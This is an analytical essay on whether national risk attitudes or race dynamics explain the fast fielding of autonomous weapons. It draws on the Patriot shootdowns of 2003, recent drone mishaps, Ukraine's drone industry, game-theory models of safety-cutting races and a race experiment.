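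Frequent fighting could shorten the time between testing and use, since engineers can hear from users within days and commanders need the weapons immediately. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is consistent with this. Israel chose the design in 2007 and deployed the first battery in March 2011, while the prime minister was still calling it experimental. The battery shot down a rocket from Gaza within two weeks.

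On the public evidence, Israel's constant conflict did not bring the Harop drone into battle quickly. Israel first sold it in 2005, to Turkey, according to DIMSE, a database on the Israeli arms trade. Its first known combat use came in 2016, when Azerbaijan, another customer, hit a bus carrying Armenian soldiers and killed at least seven people. Israel may have used the drone secretly before then.

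Israel also sold some Harpys to China in the 1990s, and the United States objected in 2004 when Israel was about to upgrade them. China thus acquired an autonomous weapon without developing or testing one, regardless of its engineers' attitudes to risk.

Neither drone has a public test record. *Loitering Munitions*, a promotional article in Naval News, reports that hundreds of Harops had a 98% mission success rate in combat, but it does not define a mission or identify who compiled the figure. If the manufacturer left out drones that never found a target, the true rate could be much lower.

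### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army had used the Patriot air-defence system for 19 years when Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if the crew approves, while one in automatic mode fires unless the crew stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s, traces the problem to the origin of its automatic mode. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have accepted many mistakes. But the Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of friendly aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but grew confident in it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned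 about this in 1992 without effect, and the Army went on to reduce crews' training and experience.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power, according to FlightGlobal (2004). The Patriot's crew fired in what they thought was self-defence, killing both airmen.

Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before firing. Ten days later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer ordered crews to ready the launchers, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired at once. The interceptor hit a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. The new safeguard failed because the officer did not know, or had forgotten, which mode the batteries were in.

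The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that the Patriots had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The Patriots also wrongly engaged coalition aircraft twice. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so this was about one error per 20,000 sorties, but the errors made up 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18%.

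Ordinary trials would probably have missed an error that occurs about once in 20,000 passes. If testers had flown 1,000 friendly aircraft past a Patriot, they would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing a wrong engagement. By the rule of three, they would have needed about 60,000 passes without one to rule out an error rate that high.

But the Army knew about some of the causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. Hawley adds that similar errors recurred in later operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Longer testing would have achieved little unless someone had the authority and the will to act on the results.

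The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon testing office, who asked why the Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the sky. Stricter rules on when to fire could have prevented the deaths without changing the machine. The Patriot's failures are among the best documented of any automated weapon because British and American investigators published findings, although the board's full report is still classified.

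### American trial mishaps in 2025 and 2026

Recent American mishaps have mostly happened in trials, before the weapons could do much harm. In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a Navy test off California, and another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed both accidents to software failure and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon paused a contract worth almost $20 million with one of these suppliers.

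In another exercise, in May 2025, more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril shut themselves down after failing to follow instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Stopping is usually the safest response when a boat malfunctions in a trial, but in battle it would leave the boat an easy target. Holliday reported in the Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* that four sailors wrote afterwards that the software posed an "extreme risk to force" unless the company corrected it immediately.

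Two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November 2025, one falling 8,000 feet. On the day of the tests, the Pentagon announced it would buy up to $50 million worth of additional Altius drones, according to Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. Anduril called the failures isolated examples among hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not establish how many flights had failed.

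The Altius's combat record is also disputed. Ukraine's security service stopped using the drone in 2024 because Russian jamming kept cutting it off, according to razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones have destroyed valuable Russian targets, and Britain's defence ministry says the Ukrainian navy is satisfied with a later delivery. All three accounts could be true if Anduril improved the drone or if the navy uses it where there is less jamming. The Ukrainian armed forces declined to comment because weapons performance is a state secret.

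On 6 April 2026 the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter built by General Atomics, crashed shortly after take-off. Its autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reports that the company and the Air Force reviewed the accident, changed the software and resumed flights by 21 May. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* notes that low-rate production had already begun. The United States was therefore building the aircraft before it had finished testing it, even in peacetime.

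These accidents do not show that American engineers are careless, because trials exist to produce failures, and a programme that reports none may be testing too gently. Outsiders know about many of the accidents only because American officials leak to reporters, which is much more dangerous in Russia. The setbacks did not stop the Navy for long. *Getting Drone Boats To The Fight Is The Hard Part* (Altman, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the Navy had used attack drone boats in combat, and that a drone boat of a type made by Saronic, one of the companies involved in the July 2025 collision, had rescued a downed F-16 pilot near the Strait of Hormuz.

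### Whether war, price or national habit explains the speed

Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when Russia invaded in February 2022 and more than 500 by 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Over those four years, national attitudes to risk cannot have changed as much as the danger to the country and the money available. The budget for buying drones reached 128 billion hryvnias in 2025.

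Ukraine had been at war in its east since 2014, and its flexible special procedure for wartime supply dated from February 2015, but seven years later it still had only those seven manufacturers. The looser rules of March 2026 came four years into the invasion and did not follow a sudden rise in the threat. By then the ministry had far more new models to check than in 2022, and the marketplace gave it another way to find the bad ones.

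The new firms may well have brought a new engineering culture, as a defender of the cultural explanation could argue. Hundreds of them must have come from outside the old defence industry, and many rely on open-source software, whose developers commonly release early and fix problems later. But the culture changed within a few years because the state opened the market and paid for the results, so it is probably not a fixed national trait.

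Ukraine and Russia both tested drones in combat, had trouble with machine vision, and turned to drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Either the war or culture could explain these similarities, because the two countries are fighting the same war and inherited the same engineering tradition. Russia has been bringing volunteer developers under state control, while Ukraine lets units choose among hundreds of suppliers. These differences probably come from institutions, since the engineering tradition is the same.

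The American company Perennial Autonomy makes the Hornet, which Ukraine fires by the thousand, and developed its AI guidance itself. Anduril, another American company, says it updates software in Ukraine while its staff work with soldiers every day. Engineers who join such companies may be unusually bold, but their nationality evidently does not stop them from working at Ukrainian speed when they have a customer at war.

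Price affects which weapons are fielded fastest. A one-way attack drone is destroyed even when it works, so when one fails, its users lose only the chance to hit the target. By contrast, the loss of one uncrewed fighter stopped American flight tests for six weeks. Ukraine's drone boats cost about $250,000 each and are mostly remote-controlled, while the more autonomous American ones can cost a few million dollars. Yet cheap drone parts were sold worldwide before 2022, and no country was using AI-guided drones by the thousand. Low prices meant armies could afford to learn from failures in combat, and the war in Ukraine gave them a reason to do so.

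The Uran-9 doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was neither cheap nor urgently needed. It might reflect a Russian habit of accepting faulty equipment, although the Pentagon's order for more Altius drones on the day of a crash looks similar. Officials and manufacturers in both countries had an interest in protecting their programmes.

The war also offers some evidence of how rivals react. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, announced that Ukraine would soon have its own equivalent of the Lancet-3 with machine vision. Ukrainian engineers had been working on the technology since at least mid-2023, mainly to overcome jamming, so they were not simply copying Russia. But the announcement came within weeks of the footage of a Lancet missing an armoured vehicle and hitting debris, and Ukraine went ahead despite the Russian drone's unreliability.

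## Models of a race between states that differ in caution

A state that fears a rival will field a weapon first may cut its own tests and field a weapon prone to accidents, even if the rival is in no hurry. The analyst Paul Scharre made this argument in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), though he denied that an arms race in AI was under way. Under one academic definition, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4–5%. The Pentagon spent only about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7% of its budget.

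Armed forces are also used to accidents. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, and accidents caused almost a third of all deaths in the forces. Scharre's main example of a cut test programme is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow called a vortex ring state but ran only 33. The same airflow caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people.

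The V-22's programme manager said the pressure came from a funding deadline. The case is good evidence that schedules can lead people to cut tests, but the moon race and the Polaris warhead are better evidence that rivalry can lead them to do so.

Scharre also called it "undoubtedly true" that Russia and China care less than the United States about safety. Chinese engineers' writings on testing make this less certain. But an American official who believes the claim has a reason to hurry whether or not it is true, and a simple calculation can show how strong that reason is.

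### A worked example with two states

Suppose two rival states are each about to field an autonomous weapon. Each must decide whether to test its weapon fully or skip most of the tests, without knowing what the other has chosen. The points in this example are invented and measure how well off each state ends up.

If both states test, each gets 50 points. If only one skips testing, it fields its weapon first and gets 60, while the other gets 20. If both skip, neither gains a lead and both have unproven weapons, so each gets 45. A state that skips also loses L points on average from accidents that harm its own side.

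The model represents caution through L, which depends on how likely an accident is, how much damage it would do and how much the state's officials care about accidents. A state may have a low L without having a reckless culture, because its engineers are so good that few weapons fail or because its government can hide accidents, as Soviet leaders did with the R-16.

If the rival tests, skipping yields 60 − L and testing yields 50, so skipping is better if L is below 10. If the rival skips, skipping yields 45 − L and testing yields 20, so skipping is better if L is below 25. A state with L under 10 therefore always skips, and a state with L over 25 never does. A state with L between 10 and 25 skips only if its rival does.

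| Expected accident losses | What the states do | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 15 | Both skip | 37 and 30 |
| 15 and 15 | Both test, or both skip | 50 each, or 30 each |
| 15 and 30 | Both test | 50 each |
| 8 and 30 | Only the state at 8 skips | 52 and 20 |

The pair at 8 and 15 matches the popular account. The less careful state skips its tests, the more careful one does the same, and both end up worse off than if they had tested. This happens only when one state is below 10 and the other is between 10 and 25. A state at 30 keeps testing even when a careless rival does not, although it loses heavily by doing so. When it faces a state at 15, both benefit because the state at 15 can rely on it to test.

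Two states at 15 could settle on both testing or both skipping, and in either case neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Let q be the chance that a state at 15 assigns to its rival skipping. Skipping then yields 45(1 − q) + 30q on average, and testing yields 50(1 − q) + 20q, so skipping is better if q is above one in three.

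For other states with L between 10 and 25, the limit is (L − 10)/15. A state at 12 skips testing once it puts the chance that the other will skip above 13%, while a state at 20 does so only above 67%. More careful states therefore keep testing under more suspicion, but two states at 15 will both skip if each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will. An outside observer might wrongly conclude from their haste that neither cared about safety.

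### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Most published models describe something more dangerous than a faulty drone. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, though they thought the model would also suit other technology races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so safety reduces performance one for one, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's machine then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own machine works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's machine works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers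 a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by Δ in capability, and both know it. To overtake a leader with safety s, the laggard must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly what it can expect to get from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes up to the point where these are equal:

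s = Δ/e

If the lead, Δ, is larger than the enmity, e, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 60%, so the risk of disaster is 40%. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the risk is 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, e, so their teams do not differ in caution. The calculation above is easy to extend to teams that do, because it uses only the laggard's enmity. Since e measures how bad losing is compared with disaster, a state that minds disaster less has, in effect, a higher e. If a careful state with an e of 0.5 led a careless state with an e of 1 by 0.3, the careful state would run a 70% risk of disaster. If the careless state led by the same amount, it would run a risk of only 40%, because the careful laggard would be less tempted to overtake. In this extended model, a careless state therefore raises the risk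 of disaster more when it is behind than when it leads.

Armstrong and colleagues also varied how much the teams know about each other. The table gives the risk of disaster in a race between two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. A higher μ means capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
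|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a team that knows both teams' capabilities takes risks if the race is close. Adding teams usually raises the risk. When e and μ are both 1 and no team knows any capability, the risk rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five.

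### How decisive the race is

In that model, the slightest lead in score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states, each with a performance equal to its capability minus its safety. A state whose performance is ahead by d wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 10 and 99% if m is 50.

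A state gains more from cutting safety when a small lead counts for more. For two equally capable states that know they are equal, the payoffs in this model lead both to choose

s = 2/(me)

or full safety if this exceeds 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both are fully safe if m is 2. Their safety falls to 44% if m is 5 and 22% if m is 10.

Decisiveness also determines whether knowing the rival's capability is dangerous. States cut safety sharply when they learn that their capabilities are close, and compete less when they learn that the gap is large. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of both capabilities was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was higher. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is harmful when enmity is high therefore depends partly on their assumption that the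 best score always wins.

Most autonomous weapons are probably toward the less decisive end of the range. A slightly better attack drone rarely wins a war, and an enemy may jam it within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected little corner-cutting in a race for the next fighter jet or tank, since the loser is only slightly worse off. A weapon that could find and destroy an enemy's nuclear missiles would be much more decisive.

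Their historical examples fit the model loosely. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is good evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can drive a build-up, but the number of missiles does not measure how well either country tested them.

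### States that mind disasters differently

Emery-Xu and colleagues also extended their model so that a disaster could be worse for one state than for another, and this version is the closest to the popular account. They found that races become safer as the average harm from a disaster rises, and that a state that cares about avoiding disasters will choose less safety against a careless rival than against another careful state.

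Some numbers show the size of the effect in one case. Suppose a disaster is worth 0 to a careful state and 0.4 to a careless one, the two are equally capable and know it, e is 0.5 and m is 8. Solving the model for each pair gives these results:

| Pair | Safety chosen | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful states | 50% each | 50% |
| One careful, one careless | 40% and 36% | 62% |
| Two careless states | 30% each | 70% |

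The careful state gives up about a fifth of its safety when it faces a careless rival. The careless state is somewhat safer than it would be against another careless state, because its careful rival competes less hard. Popular accounts usually omit this second effect.

Emery-Xu and colleagues used the extension to compare democracies with autocracies, assuming that disasters matter more to democracies. They based this assumption on research that found democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. The model's results follow from the assumption, so they are not evidence for it. Soviet leaders were careless with the R-16 and careful with Vostok in the same year, so how much a disaster matters to leaders evidently also varies within a single regime.

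### When a state that is behind takes the gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a state that is behind in a race and must decide whether to deploy a technology before it has learned how to make it safe. In the model, the laggard waits until it has caught up if it is not very capable or if the rivals are only moderately hostile. If they are very hostile and the laggard is close behind, it risks deploying early. Letting such a laggard catch up would reduce the risk to both states.

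A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why hostility and capability matter together. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses. Losing costs it E points and a disaster costs D. Deploying is worthwhile if

wE > d(D − E)

Suppose D is 100 and d is 20%. A laggard that would lose 60 points if a bitter enemy won deploys if its own chance of winning is above 13%. If the rival were milder and the loss only 20 points, the threshold would be 80%. If the first laggard were more cautious about disasters and put D at 160, its threshold would rise from 13% to 33%.

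A state that gambles on early deployment because it is behind would have no reason to do so if it were ahead. A foreign observer who saw only the early deployment could easily attribute it to the state's character rather than its position in the race.

Stafford and colleagues also warned of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risks. Suppose engineers reduce d from 20% to 5%. The laggard facing the milder rival now needs only a 20% chance of winning to justify deploying, instead of 80%. If its actual chance is 30%, it would have waited before, with no risk of disaster, but now it deploys with a 5% risk. A larger improvement, such as cutting the risk to almost nothing, could still make everyone safer.

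### Stopping when the rival cannot see it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled a race between two firms, each of which may be slow to learn that the other has stopped advancing. They suggested in a footnote that the model might also apply to countries such as the United States and China. Each firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits.

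If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there can rely on its rival to notice and do the same. If news of a stop arrives slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues, and racing forever can become an equilibrium. In a version with constant rates, this happens when the rate at which news arrives is below

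rα / (λ − α + β)

where α is how fast profits grow with a firm's own technology, β how fast a rival's progress erodes them, λ the rate at which disaster arrives and r the rate at which firms discount future profits. With the values Fudenberg and Koh used as an illustration, news would have to take more than 15 units of time on average, although disaster would arrive after about one unit if the race continued. Slow news alone is therefore a fairly small problem in that example.

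Mistrust is much more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh next supposed that each firm might face a "crazy" rival that never stops. If news takes two units of time on average, the same values give three ranges of trust:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or may race forever.
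- Above about 17%, endless racing between two rational firms becomes much less likely. If each thinks the other is as likely to be rational as not, the chance is at most about 4%.

These percentages would be quite different for another technology. The general result is that two firms that would both like to stop may race because each suspects the other of being reckless, much like the two states at 15 in the worked example.

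In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when development stops. With weapons, much of the danger comes from use, and a poorly tested drone stays dangerous after its makers stop improving it. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to the case of weapons, because its risk of disaster depends on how far capability is ahead of safety and continues during a pause.

### Which models allow for differences in caution

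Two other recent models concern very powerful AI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) had two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. They set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. They found four possible situations, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is. In "Trust", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race but fear being the only one to pause, like the two states at 15. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races, much as the state at 30 tests while the state at 8 skips. But in this model the result comes from a difference in capability and doesn't require one state to be more reckless.

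*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models two players racing for powerful AI. It leaves for later research the case in which one player would lose more from ruin than the other.

| Model | Who races | Do the racers differ in caution? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams building AI | No, all have the same enmity and the same loss from disaster |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues, main model | Two states | No |
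| Emery-Xu and colleagues, extension | Two states | Yes, a disaster can be worse for one state |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Two states | They differ in capability and share one level of hostility |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Two firms | Only in that a firm may be a reckless type that never stops |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | They differ in capability, and a catastrophe threatens both |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two players | No |

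Most of these models therefore produce dangerous races even when the players have the same attitude to risk, because hostility, a close contest, a lagging position or mistrust can each cause one. So a race in which both sides cut their tests is weak evidence that either side has a careless culture. The models also assume that players calculate correctly, and only experiments with real people can show how far that is true.

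### Whether the assumptions fit weapons

All these arguments depend on the safety-performance trade-off. In the worked example, the state that skips testing gets 60 because skipping makes it faster. If testing took no time, a state that tested would get 50 whatever its rival did, and no state would gain by skipping it.

The evidence on whether less testing saves time is mixed. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, a decision that a senior Pentagon official later called "acquisition malpractice". According to Scharre, it still took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment. Final trials are a small part of such a long programme. For a cheap drone that takes a few months to develop, the same trials could take up most of the schedule, so the trade-off between testing and speed is much more realistic for small weapons than for large ones.

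The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume that each added unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. In practice, the first tests of a weapon often find faults that would have delayed it anyway, and only the later tests are likely to slow it down, so a state might rationally cut only the later tests.

A state also gains from skipping tests only if its weapon is reliable enough to give it an advantage. Suppose that an untested weapon works well enough to matter with probability r. If only one state skips, it gets 60 points if its weapon works and 20 if it fails, in which case its rival gets 60. If both skip, each still gets 45 before accident losses are subtracted. Skipping is then the better choice against a rival that tests if L is below 40r − 30, and against a rival that skips if L is below 40r − 15.

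If r is 100%, these limits are 10 and 25, as before. At 90% they fall to 6 and 21, so the state at 8 no longer has a reason to skip first, though both states could still skip out of mistrust. At 70% the limits are −2 and 13, so the state at 15 always tests. The state at 8 then tests too, because it cannot gain by skipping against a rival that tests. A modest amount of unreliability can therefore stop the race.

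Rivals rarely know r, however, so they respond to what they believe about it. The Polaris warheads deterred the Soviet Union even though many were duds, because nobody outside the weapons laboratories knew. Cheap weapons can also give an advantage even if most of them miss.

Most published models assume that an accident is a disaster for everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of an early fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have been equally bad for all states. Accidents with autonomous weapons have so far been much more local. The Patriot killed British and American airmen, and American drone boats have endangered their own crews.

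If a careless rival's victory could destroy both states, a careful state has an extra reason to win the race, even by cutting its own tests. If the harm falls only on the careless state, that reason disappears, and the careful state may even benefit when its rival's weapon fails. In the worked example, accidents harm only the state whose weapon fails. Adding a loss of 5 points to each state whenever the other skips testing would lower the final scores of the pair at 8 and 15 to 32 and 25, but it would not change what either state does, because neither can prevent the other's accidents by skipping its own tests.

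The shared-disaster models fit best where an autonomous weapon could start or widen a war. A drone that mistakenly sinks a ship in a tense strait could harm both sides, including the one that had tested its own drones for years.

### What sharing test information could change

Scharre recommended that states improve their own testing, tell others how they do it, and avoid claiming to be in an arms race. Scharre also suggested costly signals, such as heavy spending on test facilities, which would be more convincing than statements. The effect of this openness depends on what information a state shares.

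Sharing test methods could make testing faster. If better simulators halve what a state loses by testing while its rival skips, the state that skips alone gets 55 instead of 60, and the one that tests gets 35 instead of 20. A state now does better by skipping against a rival that tests only if L is below 5, and against a rival that skips only if L is below 10. The state with an L of 15 therefore always tests, the state with an L of 8 has no reason to skip against it, and both get 50.

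But some shared knowledge makes untested weapons safer instead. If a published design fix cut each state's accident losses by 6 points, from 15 to 9, both states would always skip testing. Each would get 36, when it could have had 50 without the fix. This is the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues described. It suggests prioritizing ways to find faults sooner over partial fixes that make it tempting to field a weapon early, though a fix that removes nearly all the danger is still worth sharing.

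Evidence that a state tests its weapons can help if its rival is unsure. For a rival at 15, the evidence only has to lower the suspected chance of skipping to below one in three. But openness can do harm if it reveals that a state has skipped its trials, because a rival at 15 will then skip its own as well.

Test results also reveal capability. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with both teams at maximum enmity and μ at 2, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge lowers the risk when races are less decisive. Rivals in a close and decisive race might therefore do better to show each other that trials took place without revealing the scores. In a less decisive race, publishing the results could help by showing a weak state that is behind that it has little to gain from rushing.

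In *Racing to Ruin*, the important information is whether the rival has stopped. Faster news of this usually helps the firm that stops first, but it also gives each firm a reason to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. At a trust level of about 8%, Fudenberg and Koh found that somewhat faster news eliminated the equilibrium in which both stop together, but news had to be much faster before it was worthwhile for either to stop first. Armed forces could reduce this problem by agreeing to begin their trials on the same date, so that neither waits for the other.

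Inspections alone do not reduce the reward for being first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled competing AI companies and found that safety audits did not slow their race, because each company still gained as much from speeding up. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow down. Rival armed forces are very unlikely to publish such findings about their weapons. Allies might share the weapons themselves, which would have a similar effect to the profit-sharing pledges that Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied for AI companies in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Such pledges act like a reduction in enmity because they reduce how much the loser of the race loses.

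An agreement to test would need checks that are quick and not too burdensome. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI restraint between two countries and finds that cooperation lasts only while each country still has time to respond if the other secretly advances. The burden of monitoring must also be no greater than what either country gains. In the worked example, if both states test instead of skipping, the state at 8 gains 13 points and the state at 15 gains 20, so inspections that took 10 points from each would be worthwhile.

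The state at 8 would still be tempted to cheat, but only slightly, because being the only one to skip the tests gives it 52 points instead of 50. If inspectors could verify the tests, the state at 15 could transfer 3 points to it in return for carrying them out. The careless state would end up with 53 points and the careful one with 47, before the cost of inspections, and neither would have to change its attitude to risk.

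Without inspectors, a state at 15 would have to prove its good faith by giving up some points in a visible gesture. If the gesture persuades a rival at 15 to test, an honest state at 15 gets 50 points instead of 30, a gain of 20. A state at 8 that makes the same gesture and then secretly skips testing gets 52 instead of 37, a gain of 15. For only the honest state to benefit, the gesture would have to use up between 15 and 20 points, a large share of what is at stake. An honest state would give up much less by inviting foreign observers to a trial, because it was going to hold the trial anyway.

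## Experiments on risk-taking in a race

Formal models assume that players calculate correctly, so researchers have also paid people to race each other and observed what they did. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the popular account of autonomous weapons. The experiment tested whether people take fewer shortcuts when the danger is greater, and whether people who like risk take more.

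### The race game

The researchers recruited participants online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an average of nine rounds.

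Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe choices earned an extra 1.4 points a round. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players saw each other's past choices, progress and accumulated risk.

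The table shows what players could expect to earn in points if each made the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One always Unsafe, the other always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 each | 109 and 5 | 61 each |
| 60% | 59 each | 49 and 5 | 27 each |
| 90% | 59 each | 12 and 5 | 7 each |

At 10%, a player does better by always choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival, as does each of the two states with accident losses of 15 in the worked example of a weapons race.

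Players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a player needed only one Unsafe round to finish half a step ahead and win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one round carried only a 10% chance of a setback and raised the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

### The preregistered results

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The groups had 105 and 136 people, so there could still be a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction.

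This does not prove that people ignore danger. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made setbacks more likely, but it did not change which fixed choice was the better reply to a rival whose choice was also fixed, as the table shows.

The other registered hypotheses concerned attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 points and 70. The choice of gamble did not significantly predict who chose Unsafe. By the published estimates, people who picked the riskiest gamble might have chosen Unsafe anywhere from about 10 percentage points less often to 6 percentage points more often than people who took the guaranteed sum.

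A single gamble is a noisy measure of someone's attitude to risk, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Even so, the result is some evidence against the cultural account. The players had no superiors, rules or testing office to restrain them, so their personal attitudes had an unusually good chance to affect how they played.

### What the sample can say about nationality

Nationality was not significant either, but the experiment could hardly have detected a national difference. The analysis covered 338 people of about 46 nationalities. Because most countries had only a handful of participants, the researchers used three groups: 149 South Africans, 37 Poles and 152 others. The third group averaged three or four people per country, and risk-taking by one nationality in that group could easily have offset caution by another.

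The estimated odds of choosing Unsafe were 16% higher for South Africans than for the mixed group, and 13% lower for Poles. Both differences could be due to chance. With samples of this size, a comparison of South Africans and Poles would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 12 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Everyone also played for the same sum in pounds, which buys more in some countries than in others, so even a clear difference might have reflected the value of the stakes.

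Nationality complicates another result. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing the first data. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, compared with 56% in the other groups. The difference was significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allowed for the pairing of players and controlled for nationality, age, sex and choice of gamble. South Africans made up 69% of the new group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The lower risk probably encouraged Unsafe choices, since it made them more profitable, but the experiment cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of the change in participants.

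### Reactions to the rival

The data supported neither registered hypothesis, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest regressions, the coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 and would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The estimate depends on the statistical method. The regression that the researchers had registered for testing risk attitudes gives each pair its own baseline. Its coefficient is 0.28, which multiplies the odds by only 1.3 and just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). This coefficient may be too low, because a pair's baseline can absorb the influence its members had on each other in earlier rounds.

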